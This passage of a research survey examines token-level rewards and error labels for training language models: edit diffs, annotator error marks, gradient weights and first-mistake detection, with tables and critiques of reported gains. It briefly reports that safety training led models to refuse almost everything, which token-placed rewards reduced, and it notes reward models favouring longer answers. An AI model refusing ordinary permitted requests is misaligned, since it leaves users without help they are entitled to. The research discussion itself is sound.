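RLMEC fails in a similar way without its imitation term. Removing the term lowers the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 58.15 to 7.35 per cent, compared with 56.63 per cent before this training. Chen and colleagues say the policy can't easily find the right behaviour among so many possible texts using rewards alone. Yoon and colleagues blame an inadequate reward model that needs strong regularisation. Neither explanation has been tested separately, but the first also fits the other failures, because a penalty on a wrong solution lowers the probability of a token without showing the policy what to write instead.

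### How much do the token rewards add?

The RLMEC ablation allows a rough division of the gain. ECQA tests everyday knowledge and ARC tests school science, while the last column contains the mathematics questions from the general knowledge test MMLU. All scores are percentages correct for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Training | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.12 | 62.46 | 56.63 | 41.27 |
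| Imitation term only | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, no token-level supervision | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
| Full RLMEC without imitation | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

Averaged over the four tests, the full method scores 2.9 points higher than the starting model. Imitation alone accounts for 2.0 of those points, reinforcement learning without token-level supervision adds about 0.4, and token-level supervision adds about 0.4 more. With token-level supervision, the model answers about 15 more of the 2,194 ECQA questions correctly, but three fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K questions. The table gives no margins of error, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

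Chen and colleagues attribute the slightly higher GSM8K scores of the reduced versions to overfitting, because the training data included GSM8K problems but not MMLU problems. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but the gaps are too small to confirm it. It is also unclear whether the versions without token-level supervision kept the token weights in the imitation term. If they didn't, the last 0.4 points reflect the combined effect of rewards and weights.

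Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on corrected solutions. A baseline in the main results supports this. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the starting models, without reinforcement learning, on the models' own correct solutions and the rewriting model's corrections. In mathematics, the smaller model averaged 38.12 with this baseline and 38.23 with RLMEC, while the larger model averaged 42.96 and 44.31. On the question-answering tests, RLMEC led the baseline by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 2.3 for the larger. Ordinary PPO left the smaller model below its starting score on both kinds of task.

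Xu and colleagues also found that the corrections mattered more than the token rewards. They trained LLaMA-7B, a model from February 2023, and compared its answers with those of OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. Standard PPO won 46.5 per cent of the comparisons. PPO with Claude-2's edited answers and one score per output won 51.2 per cent, and token rewards raised this to 51.6. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points, so the last step is far too small to count as evidence. (A margin of 1.8 is about one standard error for 770 comparisons. If it is one, a 95 per cent interval would be about twice as wide.)

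The larger increase, from 46.5 to 51.2, is less reliable than it looks because Xu and colleagues did not run the standard PPO baseline themselves. They took its score from the 2023 paper that introduced their test environment, AlpacaFarm, so other details of training or judging may have differed.

Token rewards may still have made training faster. PPO with token rewards reached its best performance in two hours, compared with four for standard PPO. This fits the theory that redistributing the same total reward changes the speed of learning but not the best policy. However, the training data also differed between the two, and Xu and colleagues don't report a time for training on the edited data with one score per output.

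TLCR supplies stronger evidence for token rewards. Yoon and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in several ways and averaged three runs of each. GPT-4 then scored the answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 1 to 10:

| Training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.90 |
| PPO, one score, trained on GPT-4's corrections | 4.21 |
| FIGA | 4.35 |
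| PPO, one score, trained on the original pairs | 4.68 |
| TLCR with fixed rewards | 4.89 |
| TLCR with continuous rewards | 5.04 |

With the same corrections, token rewards scored 0.83 points more than a single score for the whole response. That is a large difference, but the total reward also changed, because token rewards add up over the response. The outputs of standard PPO scored 4.28 on the whole-response reward and 25.7 on the fixed token rewards. If all runs used the same drift penalty, larger total rewards would have let the policy move much further from its starting point. A run with the single score scaled up would have tested this.

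The table also conflicts with Xu and colleagues' result, since corrections with one score did worse here than the original preference pairs. This may be because a reward model trained on near-identical texts learns to spot small edits but ranks the policy's more varied answers poorly. Xu and colleagues' reward model should have had the same difficulty, so their borrowed baseline may explain part of the disagreement.

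The fixed version of TLCR gives a token 1 or −1 if the discriminator is at least 60 per cent confident, and 0 otherwise, so a token with $D=0.61$ gets the same reward as one with $D=0.99$. Continuous rewards gained only 0.15 on MT-Bench but won 60.76 per cent of comparisons on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. This would make sense if GPT-4's edits are inconsistent, because the continuous reward stays near zero for words that GPT-4 sometimes inserts and sometimes removes, and stays large for words it consistently inserts or removes.

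### The same total in a different place

Zhou and colleagues ran the cleanest test of placement. In one version of their method, each token receives its own score. In the other, PPO receives the sum of the same scores at the end of the response. A finished text has the same total reward either way, so the best policy is the same in theory, and any difference must come from how well PPO learns. GPT-4 compared the results with the starting models, and the win rates, in per cent, were:

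| Task and model | Ordinary PPO | Scores summed at the end | Scores on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries, Gemma-2B | 61 | 80 | 83 |
| Dialogue summaries, Llama 2 7B | 54 | 78 | 81 |
| Safety, Gemma-2B | 59 | 71 | 88 |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | 60 | 64 | 81 |

For dialogue summaries, most of the improvement came from the new reward model, and placement added 3 points. On safety, placement added 17 points for both models. It also helped prevent the model from refusing almost everything, a known side effect of safety training. A separate reward model scored Llama 2's helpfulness at −2.65 before training. The score fell to −12.23 with ordinary PPO, −8.22 with the summed scores and −4.03 with the token scores.

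The placement of rewards made little difference on a third task, summarizing Reddit posts. Models trained with token scores won 67.9 per cent of comparisons against ordinary PPO for Gemma-2B and 72.1 per cent for Llama 2, while those trained with summed scores won 66.8 and 72.9 per cent. The paper prints wide margins beside its win rates, such as 74.1 ± 19.2 per cent in the safety comparison. Nearly all these margins equal $p(1-p)$ for a win rate $p$, which is the variance of a single comparison, so they don't show how uncertain the averages are.

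The reward model that produced these results was trained on whole preferred responses, without minimal edits, so precise corrections were evidently not necessary for a benefit, as with Yao and colleagues' imitation edits. The rewriting objective may have helped by reducing the incentive to write longer responses. In the dialogue summary data, the preferred response was the longer one in 61 per cent of cases, and ordinary PPO raised Gemma-2B's average length from 147 to 162, compared with 149 when token scores were used.

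Zhou and colleagues also had the reward model rewrite the starting model's responses. The policies trained with token scores won between 73 and 82 per cent of comparisons with these rewrites, so in this case reinforcement learning did more than teach the policy to copy the reward model's corrections.

### When the judge shares the editor's taste

Xu and colleagues used Claude-2 to edit the training data and Claude to judge the results. If the two models favor similar text, a policy that imitates the edits will win more comparisons even if it makes no fewer errors. Both of their trained policies learned from Claude-2's edits, so this bias affects the comparison with standard PPO more than the comparison between one score and token rewards.

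Training a reward model on the edits published by Xu and colleagues carries a serious risk of teaching it that fuller answers are better. In one example, the original answer explains how machine-learning algorithms work and contains no obvious error, yet Claude-2's supposedly minimal revision lengthens it from 89 to 138 words by adding explanations and a new closing sentence. Xu and colleagues report that training on edits raised their reward model's accuracy from 58.2 to 85.2 per cent. If the test pairs also contained Claude-2's edits, the model could often have chosen correctly by picking the longer text.

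GPT-4 likewise edited the training data for TLCR and judged both automatic tests, so Yoon and colleagues also asked five people to choose the best of four responses to each of 100 prompts. TLCR received 45.23 per cent of the votes, compared with 25 per cent for an even split. The votes are better evidence than the automatic tests that people liked the results. But they cannot show that token rewards caused the improvement, because the four methods did not include PPO with a single score trained on GPT-4's corrections.

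RLMEC's tests have right answers, which leaves less room for a judge's taste, and there token-level supervision added little. Taste may still have affected training. Chen and colleagues tried rewriting models of both sizes with policies of both sizes, and each policy did best with the rewriting model of its own size:

| Policy | Rewriting model | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
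| 7B | 7B | 62.12 | 38.23 |
| 7B | 13B | 61.32 | 37.46 |
| 13B | 7B | 66.40 | 43.74 |
| 13B | 13B | 68.61 | 44.31 |

The larger rewriting model made the smaller policy slightly worse, although one would expect it to find errors at least as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that models with the same origin have similar distributions, so their feedback is more appropriate. That would make sense if a rewriting model with a different style gave a low probability to correct wording unlike its own, because the penalty would then reflect the difference in style. The corrected solutions in the imitation term would also be less like the policy's own writing, so the experiment can't show which effect mattered.

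### Rewards for the policy's own edits

In some tasks, the policy repairs a faulty text, so a diff between its input and output shows what it changed. Nobody needs to correct the policy's output to locate these changes.

In *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (Li and Wan, 2026), a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B (2024) writes eight candidate corrections for each faulty sentence. Li and Wan pair the candidates and, in each pair, prefer the one that needs fewer character edits to match a reference correction, which gives about 188,000 pairs. Their reward model scores each token of a candidate and the sentence as a whole.

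The token scores enter the training loss as a weighted average. The first token of each edit has a weight of 6, the other tokens in the edit have a weight of 3, and unchanged tokens have a weight of 1. After a deletion, the next remaining token gets the weight of 6, because the deleted word leaves no token to mark. In a 20-token sentence with one two-token replacement, the total weight is 6 + 3 + 18 = 27. The replacement makes up a third of that total, compared with a tenth under equal weights.

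These weights help train only the reward model. The policy then learns through GRPO from a single score for each sentence. Li and Wan leave token-level rewards for GRPO to future work.

Li and Wan report $F_{0.5}$, which combines precision (the share of the policy's edits that are right) with recall (the share of the necessary edits that it makes) and counts precision more heavily. On the FCGEC benchmark, their policy reached 61.29, against 57.33 for reinforcement learning that rewards only exact matches with a reference. Precision rose from 60.68 to 68.98 per cent, while recall fell from 46.95 to 42.39 per cent. The weights might contribute to the lower recall, because a missed error leaves no edit to emphasise, though Li and Wan don't test that.

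Their ablations measure the reward model alone. It chooses the best of 16 candidates for each sentence in the validation set:

| Reward model, without initial fine-tuning on grammar | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|
| Sentence loss and margin loss, no token loss | 57.67 |
| With token loss, weights 1 and 1 | 56.89 |
| With token loss, weights 3 and 3 | 57.76 |
| With token loss, weights 4 and 2 | 57.90 |
| With token loss, weights 6 and 3 | 58.15 |
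| With token loss, weights 8 and 4 | 57.91 |
| With token loss, weights 10 and 5 | 58.08 |

The first weight applies to the first token of an edit, and the second to the rest of the edit. Weighting all tokens equally was worse than having no token loss, while giving edits more weight gained at most 0.48 points. Li and Wan explain that unchanged tokens otherwise dominate the loss. They also conclude that the first token should get extra weight, since weights of 6 and 3 did better than 3 and 3. But the score fell again with 8 and 4, so differences of a few tenths may be noise.

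Li and Wan did not run GRPO with a reward model that lacked the weights, so the weights' effect on the trained policy is unknown. They did compare their policy with one trained by DPO on the same pairs. Their policy scored 58.61 on the validation set, and the DPO policy scored 54.80. The paper also reports the same score, 58.61, for the complete reward model's choice among 16 candidates. This may be a coincidence, but if one of the figures is in the wrong place, the comparison with DPO could be misleading.

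For program repair, *BoostAPR* (2026) gives edited lines their own rewards in PPO. The policy writes a patch as a diff against the faulty program. One reward model scores the whole patch, and another divides that score among the edited lines. Each token in a line receives an equal part of the line's share. For example, if a patch scores 1 and a seven-token line has a share of 0.7, each token in that line receives 0.1. Headers and unchanged context lines receive nothing, and the final token carries a penalty of up to 1.5 if the output is not a valid patch.

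This division is reasonable for a patch because the context lines only copy the program. However, it can't assign blame to a line that the policy should have changed but didn't. The same limitation arises in grammar correction.

Other recent work chooses the important tokens without a diff. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trains models to use software tools in several languages and multiplies the reward on the values a model passes to a tool by 1.5 or 3. This improved GRPO but made PPO unstable, which the paper attributes to how PPO normalises rewards across a batch. A weighting scheme that works with one algorithm may therefore fail with another, even when the developer knows which tokens matter. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* derives its weights from a reward model. In one example, a response replaces "Greek Empire" with "Ancient Greece",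 and the word that introduces the correction, "accurately", gets a very high weight.

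## Experiments that locate the important tokens in other ways

To produce a diff, an editor has to rewrite the text. People can instead highlight the faulty words without rewriting them, and some algorithms look for the important tokens in a model's gradients or probabilities. A developer could in principle use any of these methods in place of a diff, but few experiments compare them with diffs directly. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the diff did better than ChatGPT's judgments of which words matter. Experiments with the other methods mostly compare them with training on whole answers.

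### Marking errors without correcting them

A *direct error mark* is a span that an annotator highlights as wrong without rewriting it. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) compared these marks with corrections. They recruited ten native speakers of German, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, to work on machine translations of English TED talks. Each person corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for each of 100 more.

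A marked translation $\hat y$ can go straight into a weighted loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\delta_t\log\pi(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t}),\qquad \delta_t=\begin{cases}0.5 & \text{unmarked word}\\ -0.5 & \text{marked word}\end{cases}$$

Training on the marks makes the unmarked words more likely and the marked ones less likely. Kreutzer and colleagues used the corrections for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with equal weight on every word. Their study therefore compares marks with corrected texts, and it doesn't test the labels that a diff between the original outputs and the corrections would give.

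Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one, and required 0.6 clicks or keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's conclusion that marking takes several orders of magnitude less effort. The table shows how well the trained models translated new sentences, judged against independent references. Lower TER scores are better, as are higher BLEU and METEOR scores, which measure overlap with the reference.

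| Training | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrected sentences (1,035) | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| A fifth of the corrected sentences | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| All marked sentences (1,042) | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| The same, with weights of 1 and 0 | 57.5 | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| The same, with one weight per sentence | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |

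For the same number of sentences, marks were as useful as corrections on two of the three measures. Making a fifth of the corrections took about as long as making all the marks, and for that amount of time marks did better on TER and BLEU and equally well on METEOR. Three bilingual raters also compared the new translations with the starting model's. They judged 64 per cent of the translations from the model trained on marks to be at least as good, against 65.2 per cent for the model trained on corrections. However, the model trained on corrections more often produced strictly better translations, in 49.1 per cent of cases against 43.0 per cent.

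The row with one weight per sentence is the most informative about credit assignment. Every word in a sentence received the same weight, computed from the share of words in that sentence that the annotator had marked. This discards the position of the marks, yet the results were worse by only 0.2 points of TER and 0.1 of BLEU. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from knowing which sentences were good rather than which words were bad. Random marks did worse, but they covered about half of all words, so they differed from the real marks in number as well as position.

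The penalty worked for Kreutzer and colleagues, but FIGA's penalty, which is the same size, made the model worse when it applied to every removed token. Marks may contain fewer harmless words than diffs do. But Kreutzer and colleagues also had far less data, and their loss rewards every unmarked word, which could prevent the damage by itself.

Some evidence suggests that marks are cleaner than labels derived from corrections. Annotators changed more than twice as many words when correcting translations as they highlighted when marking errors. They left 26 per cent of sentences unmarked, but only three sentences uncorrected. The marked and corrected sentences were different but of similar quality. Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the gap partly to over-editing, and one of their examples shows its effect on a diff. The machine translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald".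 The error is "dicker", which suits a thick book but not a dense forest. The post-editor wrote "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald", so a diff labels "war", "ein" and "dicker" as BAD. Replacing "war" was a matter of taste, and "ein" had to become "einen" only because of the new verb phrase. An annotator marking errors would have needed to mark only "dicker".

The other part of the gap comes from errors that the annotators couldn't mark. When the machine translated "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife", it left out "ordinarily", so there was no word to highlight. Wrong word order caused the same problem. Participants asked for a way to mark missing text and misplaced phrases. When they could choose between marking and correcting, they commonly corrected sentences that needed insertions or reordering and marked those with wrong words. Corrections cover omissions, but they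 also include more harmless changes and can leave errors in place. For example, the machine turned the program name "cadnano" into "Caboano", and the error remained in the post-edit.

Marks were less consistent than corrections. Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement by Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement between annotators was 0.20 for marking and 0.54 for correcting. When annotators repeated a sentence, their agreement with themselves was 0.52 for marking and 0.82 for correcting. These figures compare the share of words that each person marked or changed in a sentence, so two people who marked different words could still count as agreeing perfectly.

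In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used human annotations of faulty spans in reinforcement learning for language models. Annotators highlighted the spans in long answers and named the type of fault, such as a false or an irrelevant statement, which a diff doesn't do. The researchers then trained separate reward models on the different types of fault and used them to score answers segment by segment.

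### Where the rejected answer first goes wrong

Other methods need no annotator to point at words. The weights that Dutulescu and colleagues use in DPO spare rejected tokens whose penalty would interfere with learning the preferred answer. Let $g_t$ be the gradient that would make token $t$ of the rejected answer more likely, $g^+$ the gradient for the preferred answer in the same pair, and $\bar g^+$ the average of $g^+$ over the whole dataset. The token's score and weight are

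$$s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t,g^+\rangle,\langle g_t,\bar g^+\rangle\big),\qquad w_t=\sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_j|s_j|}\Big)$$

A score of zero gives a weight of 0.5, and a higher score gives a smaller one.

Dutulescu and colleagues conclude that tokens get more weight where the rejected answer first departs from the preferred behaviour, and less where they merely follow from the error. The published examples show this pattern, which diffs lack. In one, the prompt asks for a list of the drug combinations in a sentence, with no other text. The rejected answer wraps its list in code-block markers and invents a combination of the gene ASS1 and a laboratory technique. The opening marker, "ASS" and the invented entry's label get larger weights than the rest of the gene's name and the closing marker.

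A diff against the preferred answer would label all these tokens alike, as it does the knock-on changes in the answer about the Earth's crust. If the pattern held in that answer, the first "iron" would receive the heaviest penalty. But the observation rests on only three examples, and the contrast is mild, since the largest possible weight, 0.73, is only 2.7 times the smallest.

Predictability may explain part of the pattern. Once a model has written "ASS", the "1" is easy to predict, and a token that the model is almost certain of has a very small gradient. Its score is therefore close to zero and its weight close to 0.5, whether or not it caused the error. This would still be an improvement on FIGA's threshold, which exempts the surprising start of a wrong phrase and penalises its predictable end.

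The gain of 0.97 points over DPO is weaker evidence for the method than it first appears. Dutulescu and colleagues trained their own model with a learning rate five times that of the DPO baseline. In a separate comparison with equal learning rates, the two methods behaved similarly when β was large enough to keep the model close to its starting point. The difference appeared at small values of β, where DPO lost almost all its performance. At the smallest value, 0.002, they also tested two simpler kinds of weight:

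| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

Halving the penalty everywhere prevented most of the collapse. Putting the weights in the right places added 2.09 points on average, and more than half of that came from HumanEval+. This is consistent with the gains from masking unchanged lines of code.

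These tests don't include a diff. The closest baseline, AAO, lowers the weight of a token if the other answer contains a similar one, and it averaged 40.52 against DPO's 41.02. But AAO ignores word order and context, so it resembles the "bag of words" that did worse than the diff in Guo and colleagues' experiment. A test against a real diff would be worthwhile if only because computing the gradient weights took about 63 hours of processor time, compared with 40 for a training run, while a diff of the same pairs takes almost none.

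Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, look for the first mistake directly. Their student model writes several solutions to a mathematics or coding problem. A larger teacher model solves the same problem, and if its solution passes an automatic check, the teacher uses it to find the first wrong step in each failed attempt. Let $A_{\text{cor}}$ and $A_{\text{inc}}$ be GRPO's advantages for correct and wrong solutions. Han and colleagues divide the wrong solutions in two at the first mistake, position $p$:

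$$A_t=\begin{cases}A_{\text{cor}}-b & \text{correct solution}\\ \lambda A_{\text{cor}}-b & \text{wrong solution, } t<p\\ A_{\text{inc}}-b & \text{wrong solution, } t\ge p\end{cases}$$

The constant $b$ makes the average advantage zero. In the experiments, λ is zero because a positive value would reward the model for writing longer openings.

Suppose the student writes four solutions of 100 tokens each, and two are correct while the other two go wrong after 60 tokens. GRPO assigns 1 to every token of the correct solutions and −1 to every token of the wrong ones. With the paper's method, $b$ is 0.3, so tokens in the correct solutions get 0.7, those in the sound openings of the wrong ones get −0.3, and those after the mistake get −1.3. The paper's abstract describes the advantage of the opening as positive, but with λ at zero this happens only if the faulty remainder is longer, on average, than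 a whole correct solution. Otherwise the method only reduces the penalty on the sound opening.

In the pencil problem, the diff misses the incorrect "38" because the editor checked only the last number, whereas a good teacher would find that error in the first sentence. But the method then also penalises everything that follows, including the words "After giving away 8" and the final "30", which is the right result of subtracting 8 from 38. Han and colleagues argue that judging the later steps adds little information once the reasoning has gone wrong, which is a reason to ignore those steps rather than penalise them.

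Teachers don't always find where the reasoning goes wrong. On 50 wrong solutions with human annotations, a leading model that could consult a correct reference solution came within one sentence of the annotator's choice in 80 per cent of cases. The smaller Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B did so in 57 and 52 per cent. Han and colleagues still report an improvement of 7 per cent over GRPO across 12 combinations of models and tasks. Their method did best in all 12, including against a version of GRPO in which the teacher judged whole solutions. The boundary between good and bad reasoning was apparently useful even when it was a few sentences off.

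None of the baselines uses corrections. A direct comparison would be easy to run, since the first change in a diff could replace the teacher's choice. This substitute would probably do well if the editor had repaired the solution from the first faulty step onward, and badly if they had only changed the answer.

### Asking a reward model or the policy itself

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* finds important tokens with a reward model that scores only whole answers. Let $g_t$ be the direction in which the policy's raw scores for the possible next tokens would have to move to please the reward model, and $k_t$ the direction that makes the token the policy actually wrote more likely. Their product decides how GRPO's advantage $A$ is spread over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

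$$d_t=\langle g_t,k_t\rangle,\qquad \tilde A_t=A\cdot T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A d_j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how unequal the shares can be. In a good answer, the largest share goes to tokens that the reward model favors, but in a bad answer $A$ is negative, so the largest share goes to tokens it disfavors. The average weight stays at 1, so the method redistributes credit without changing the total.

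*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* includes one of the clearest tests of whether it matters which tokens receive more weight. With Qwen3-14B-Base, the policy trained with the paper's token weights won 49.6 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 37.4 per cent for ordinary GRPO. Shuffling the same weights among the tokens of each answer lowered the win rate to 32.6 per cent, below GRPO. Unequal weights alone therefore did not help, and their placement made a difference of 17 points. The benefit was much smaller for the instruction-tuned version of the same model, where the gain over GRPO was less than one point. The spread between runs was 1.6 points, and the paper gives no spread for the baselines.

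These weights show which words affect the reward model's score, and that score can differ from the truth, just as an editor's judgment can. They also don't always mark where an error starts. In the published example, an answer lists rainfall in the Amazon under the heading "Tap water", and the weights highlight "water", although the mistake began with "Tap". The comparison covers two other ways of dividing a reward model's score among tokens, but no edit-derived labels. A fair test would give the same preference pairs to an editor and to a reward model, then train one policy with the token-level rewards from each.

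Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, use only the policy's own probabilities. Their concern is preference data in which annotators sometimes chose the wrong answer. They rank every token in a training batch by its probability, from 0 for the least likely to 1 for the most likely. If the token at position $t$ has rank $F^w_t$ in the preferred answer and $F^l_t$ in the rejected one, both receive the weight

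$$w_t=\gamma\exp\big(-\rho\,(F^l_t-F^w_t)\big)$$

in the DPO loss. (A figure caption omits the minus sign, but the argument requires it.) If the policy finds the rejected token much more likely than the preferred one, the method takes this as a sign that the label may be wrong and reduces the weight.

In theory, the best weight for a token decreases with the product of its gradient size and the chance that its label is wrong. The ranks stand in for this product because they take little compute. In a sample of 8,752 tokens, the correlation between the ranks and the product was 0.45, so the ranks account for only about a fifth of the product's variation.

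Zhu and colleagues tested the method by reversing 30 per cent of the preferences in a dataset. Llama 2 7B trained with the method won 67.6 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT, against 56.8 per cent with DPO and 64.8 per cent with the best alternative, which selects training examples. For Qwen3-4B, the method and that alternative were nearly level, at 53.6 and 53.8 per cent. The experiment reversed whole pairs, so it tests resistance to wrong preference labels and can't show whether the method finds wrong words. Setting γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3 keeps every weight between 1.11 and 2.02, so part of the gain over DPO could come from the larger overall weight, which acts like a larger β.

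This rule could give too little weight to an editor's corrections. A model that wrote "iron" probably found it more likely than "aluminum", and the rule lowers the weight in that case. If "iron" had a rank of 0.9 and "aluminum" one of 0.2, the weight would be 1.22, compared with 1.5 for two equally likely tokens. The model's confidence in its mistake would therefore reduce the weight on the correction. The method also pairs tokens by position, so a single inserted word would match every later word with the wrong partner. Aligning the tokens with a diff would fix the pairing but not the weighting.

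### Roles in a record and reactions from users

In structured output, a developer can often tell which tokens matter before seeing any answer. Fodeh and colleagues' *TAB-PO* and the related *PVminerLLM2* therefore weight each token by its role in the record, so that content counts for more than formatting. These weights don't depend on an editor's choices, but they only show which tokens are important. The developer still needs a preferred record to know whether a label is right. A diff of two records would find the differing label without a list of roles, though it would also mark harmless formatting differences. Weighting by role doesn't carry over easily to ordinary prose, which has no fixed fields.

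Coding agents read files, run commands and edit programs over many steps, so the useful unit of credit for them may be a step instead of a token. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses people's reactions during such work as training signals. A complaint such as "that's the wrong file" can give the preceding step a *polarity label*, which marks it as good or bad, without anybody rewriting the code. Alibaba's Qwen Team reports improvements on five internal benchmarks, including a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one of them. Outsiders can't check these tests, and the gains don't show how step labels would compare with labels from a diff of the user's own code changes.

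Users may also notice a mistake long after the agent made it. If an agent misreads the task at its third step and the user objects at the tenth, labeling the tenth step misses the source of the mistake, just as the editor did by changing only the last number in the pencil problem.

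## Studies that compare edit-derived labels with direct error marks

Kreutzer and colleagues found a gap between marked and corrected words, but the marks and corrections came from different sets of sentences. Two later studies allow a closer comparison because their annotators marked errors in machine translations that already had post-edits. In both studies, annotators accepted many of the words that post-editors had changed.

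### The same sentences, marked and corrected

Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, collected error marks for a competition on explaining quality ratings. They took 1,000 sentences translated from Estonian into English and 1,000 from Romanian into English from MLQE-PE, whose word tags come from post-edits. Three annotators per language rated each translation. Unless they thought it perfect, the guidelines asked them to highlight all the words that justified the rating and no others. A word counts as wrong if at least two annotators highlighted it.

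| Words labelled wrong, in per cent | Direct marks | Post-edit tags |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian to English, translation | 18 | 26 |
| Romanian to English, translation | 13 | 22 |
| Estonian to English, source text | 14 | 22 |
| Romanian to English, source text | 9 | 20 |

Annotators recorded an omission by highlighting the source words that the machine had left out. The gap between edit-derived labels and direct error marks is just as wide in the source text, so it can't be explained by annotators having no way to mark missing text. Fomicheva and colleagues give two other reasons. Repairing one error may require changes to several related words, and the program that aligns the two texts adds its own mistakes.

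A Romanian example from Fomicheva and colleagues shows how much the labels can depend on the program that compares the two texts. The machine translation was "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal." The post-editor changed this to "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians." All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", two highlighted "Austria" and "in", and one highlighted "20" and "August". The post-edit tags mark every word as BAD, which Fomicheva and colleagues attribute to an edit distance that doesn't allow shifts.

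The result also depended on how the program chose between equally short edit scripts. Without shifts, the shortest scripts have 12 edits. One of them keeps "Serbian troops" and "pursuing", but the program evidently chose another, which replaces every word. With shifts, and ignoring capital letters, a program could move "on 20 August" to the front and replace only "started", "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal". The last three are exactly the words that most annotators highlighted, and the change from "started" to "began" is preferential. Most of the disagreement in this sentence therefore came from how the texts were compared and not from the editor, though one example can't show how common this is.

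### A corpus of direct marks for German and Chinese

*Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger corpus, HJQE, for translations from English into German and Chinese. Its sentences also come from MLQE-PE, with 7,000 per language for training and 1,000 for validation. The annotators, who had studied translation, saw the source sentence and its translation but not the post-edit. Two annotators marked each sentence, and if they disagreed, it went to two others until a pair agreed. Another translator then checked 400 samples to ensure that more than 98 per cent of the annotations were accurate.

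In the training data, the annotators marked 9.6 per cent of the German words as BAD, while the post-edit tags marked 28.1 per cent. For Chinese, the figures were 16.6 and 54.3 per cent. (The MLQE-PE paper gives lower shares for its own tags, 16.0 and 30.5 per cent, apparently because it counts the gaps between words as well.)

The difference is even clearer for whole sentences. The annotators found no error in 468 of the 1,000 German validation sentences and 499 of the Chinese ones, but only 78 German and 5 Chinese sentences have no BAD words under the post-edit tags. The diff therefore labels words as wrong in at least 390 German and 494 Chinese sentences that the annotators accepted in full.

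Part of the gap arises because the annotators were instructed to mark bad grammar and anything that distorted the meaning, but not synonyms or minor punctuation problems. In one example, the source reads "It is happy for me to be asked to speak here." The post-editor moved the phrase for "I am very happy" to the end of the Chinese sentence and replaced the words for "asked" and "speak". The tags mark five of the eight words as BAD, while the annotators marked none. The annotators' labels are better for finding errors in meaning, but a developer who also cares about smooth phrasing might want some of the post-editor's changes.

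The procedure may also have favoured sparse marks. If two people had to mark exactly the same words to count as agreeing, they would agree at once when neither marked anything, but not when they marked the same error with different boundaries.

Edit-derived labels are sometimes more precise than direct error marks. In a sentence about a Cossack leader whom his captors "impaled on hooks", the phrase was machine-translated into Chinese as "bumped on the hook". The annotators marked the whole Chinese clause, while a word-by-word diff against the post-edit marks only the verb and the noun for "hook" and leaves out the three small words that both versions share. The diff is better here for a token-level penalty because the verb is the real mistake. In the same sentence, the annotators accepted the machine's Chinese version of the leader's title, which the post-editor had replaced with the title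 in Latin letters. The Chinese version ends in 号, a character that normally follows a ship's name, so the annotators may have missed an error.

Yang and colleagues describe post-edit tags as fragmented and human marks as more unified. *Rethink about the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same study, also gives the lengths of the marked spans. From its counts, a BAD span in Chinese averages 3.4 words in the direct marks and 2.9 in the post-edit tags. In German, the directly marked spans are shorter, averaging 1.7 words compared with 2.0 in the post-edit tags. The German marks look more unified mainly because there are fewer of them.

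### The greatest possible overlap

The totals limit how many words both methods could have marked, but they don't show which words those were. Suppose the post-editors changed a share $e$ of all words and the annotators marked a smaller share $d$. In the best case for edit-derived labels, the post-editors changed every word the annotators marked, so the annotators marked $d/e$ of the changed words.

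Cohen's *kappa* is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement one would expect if both sides had marked the same numbers of words at random:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_c}{1-p_c},\qquad p_c=ed+(1-e)(1-d)$$

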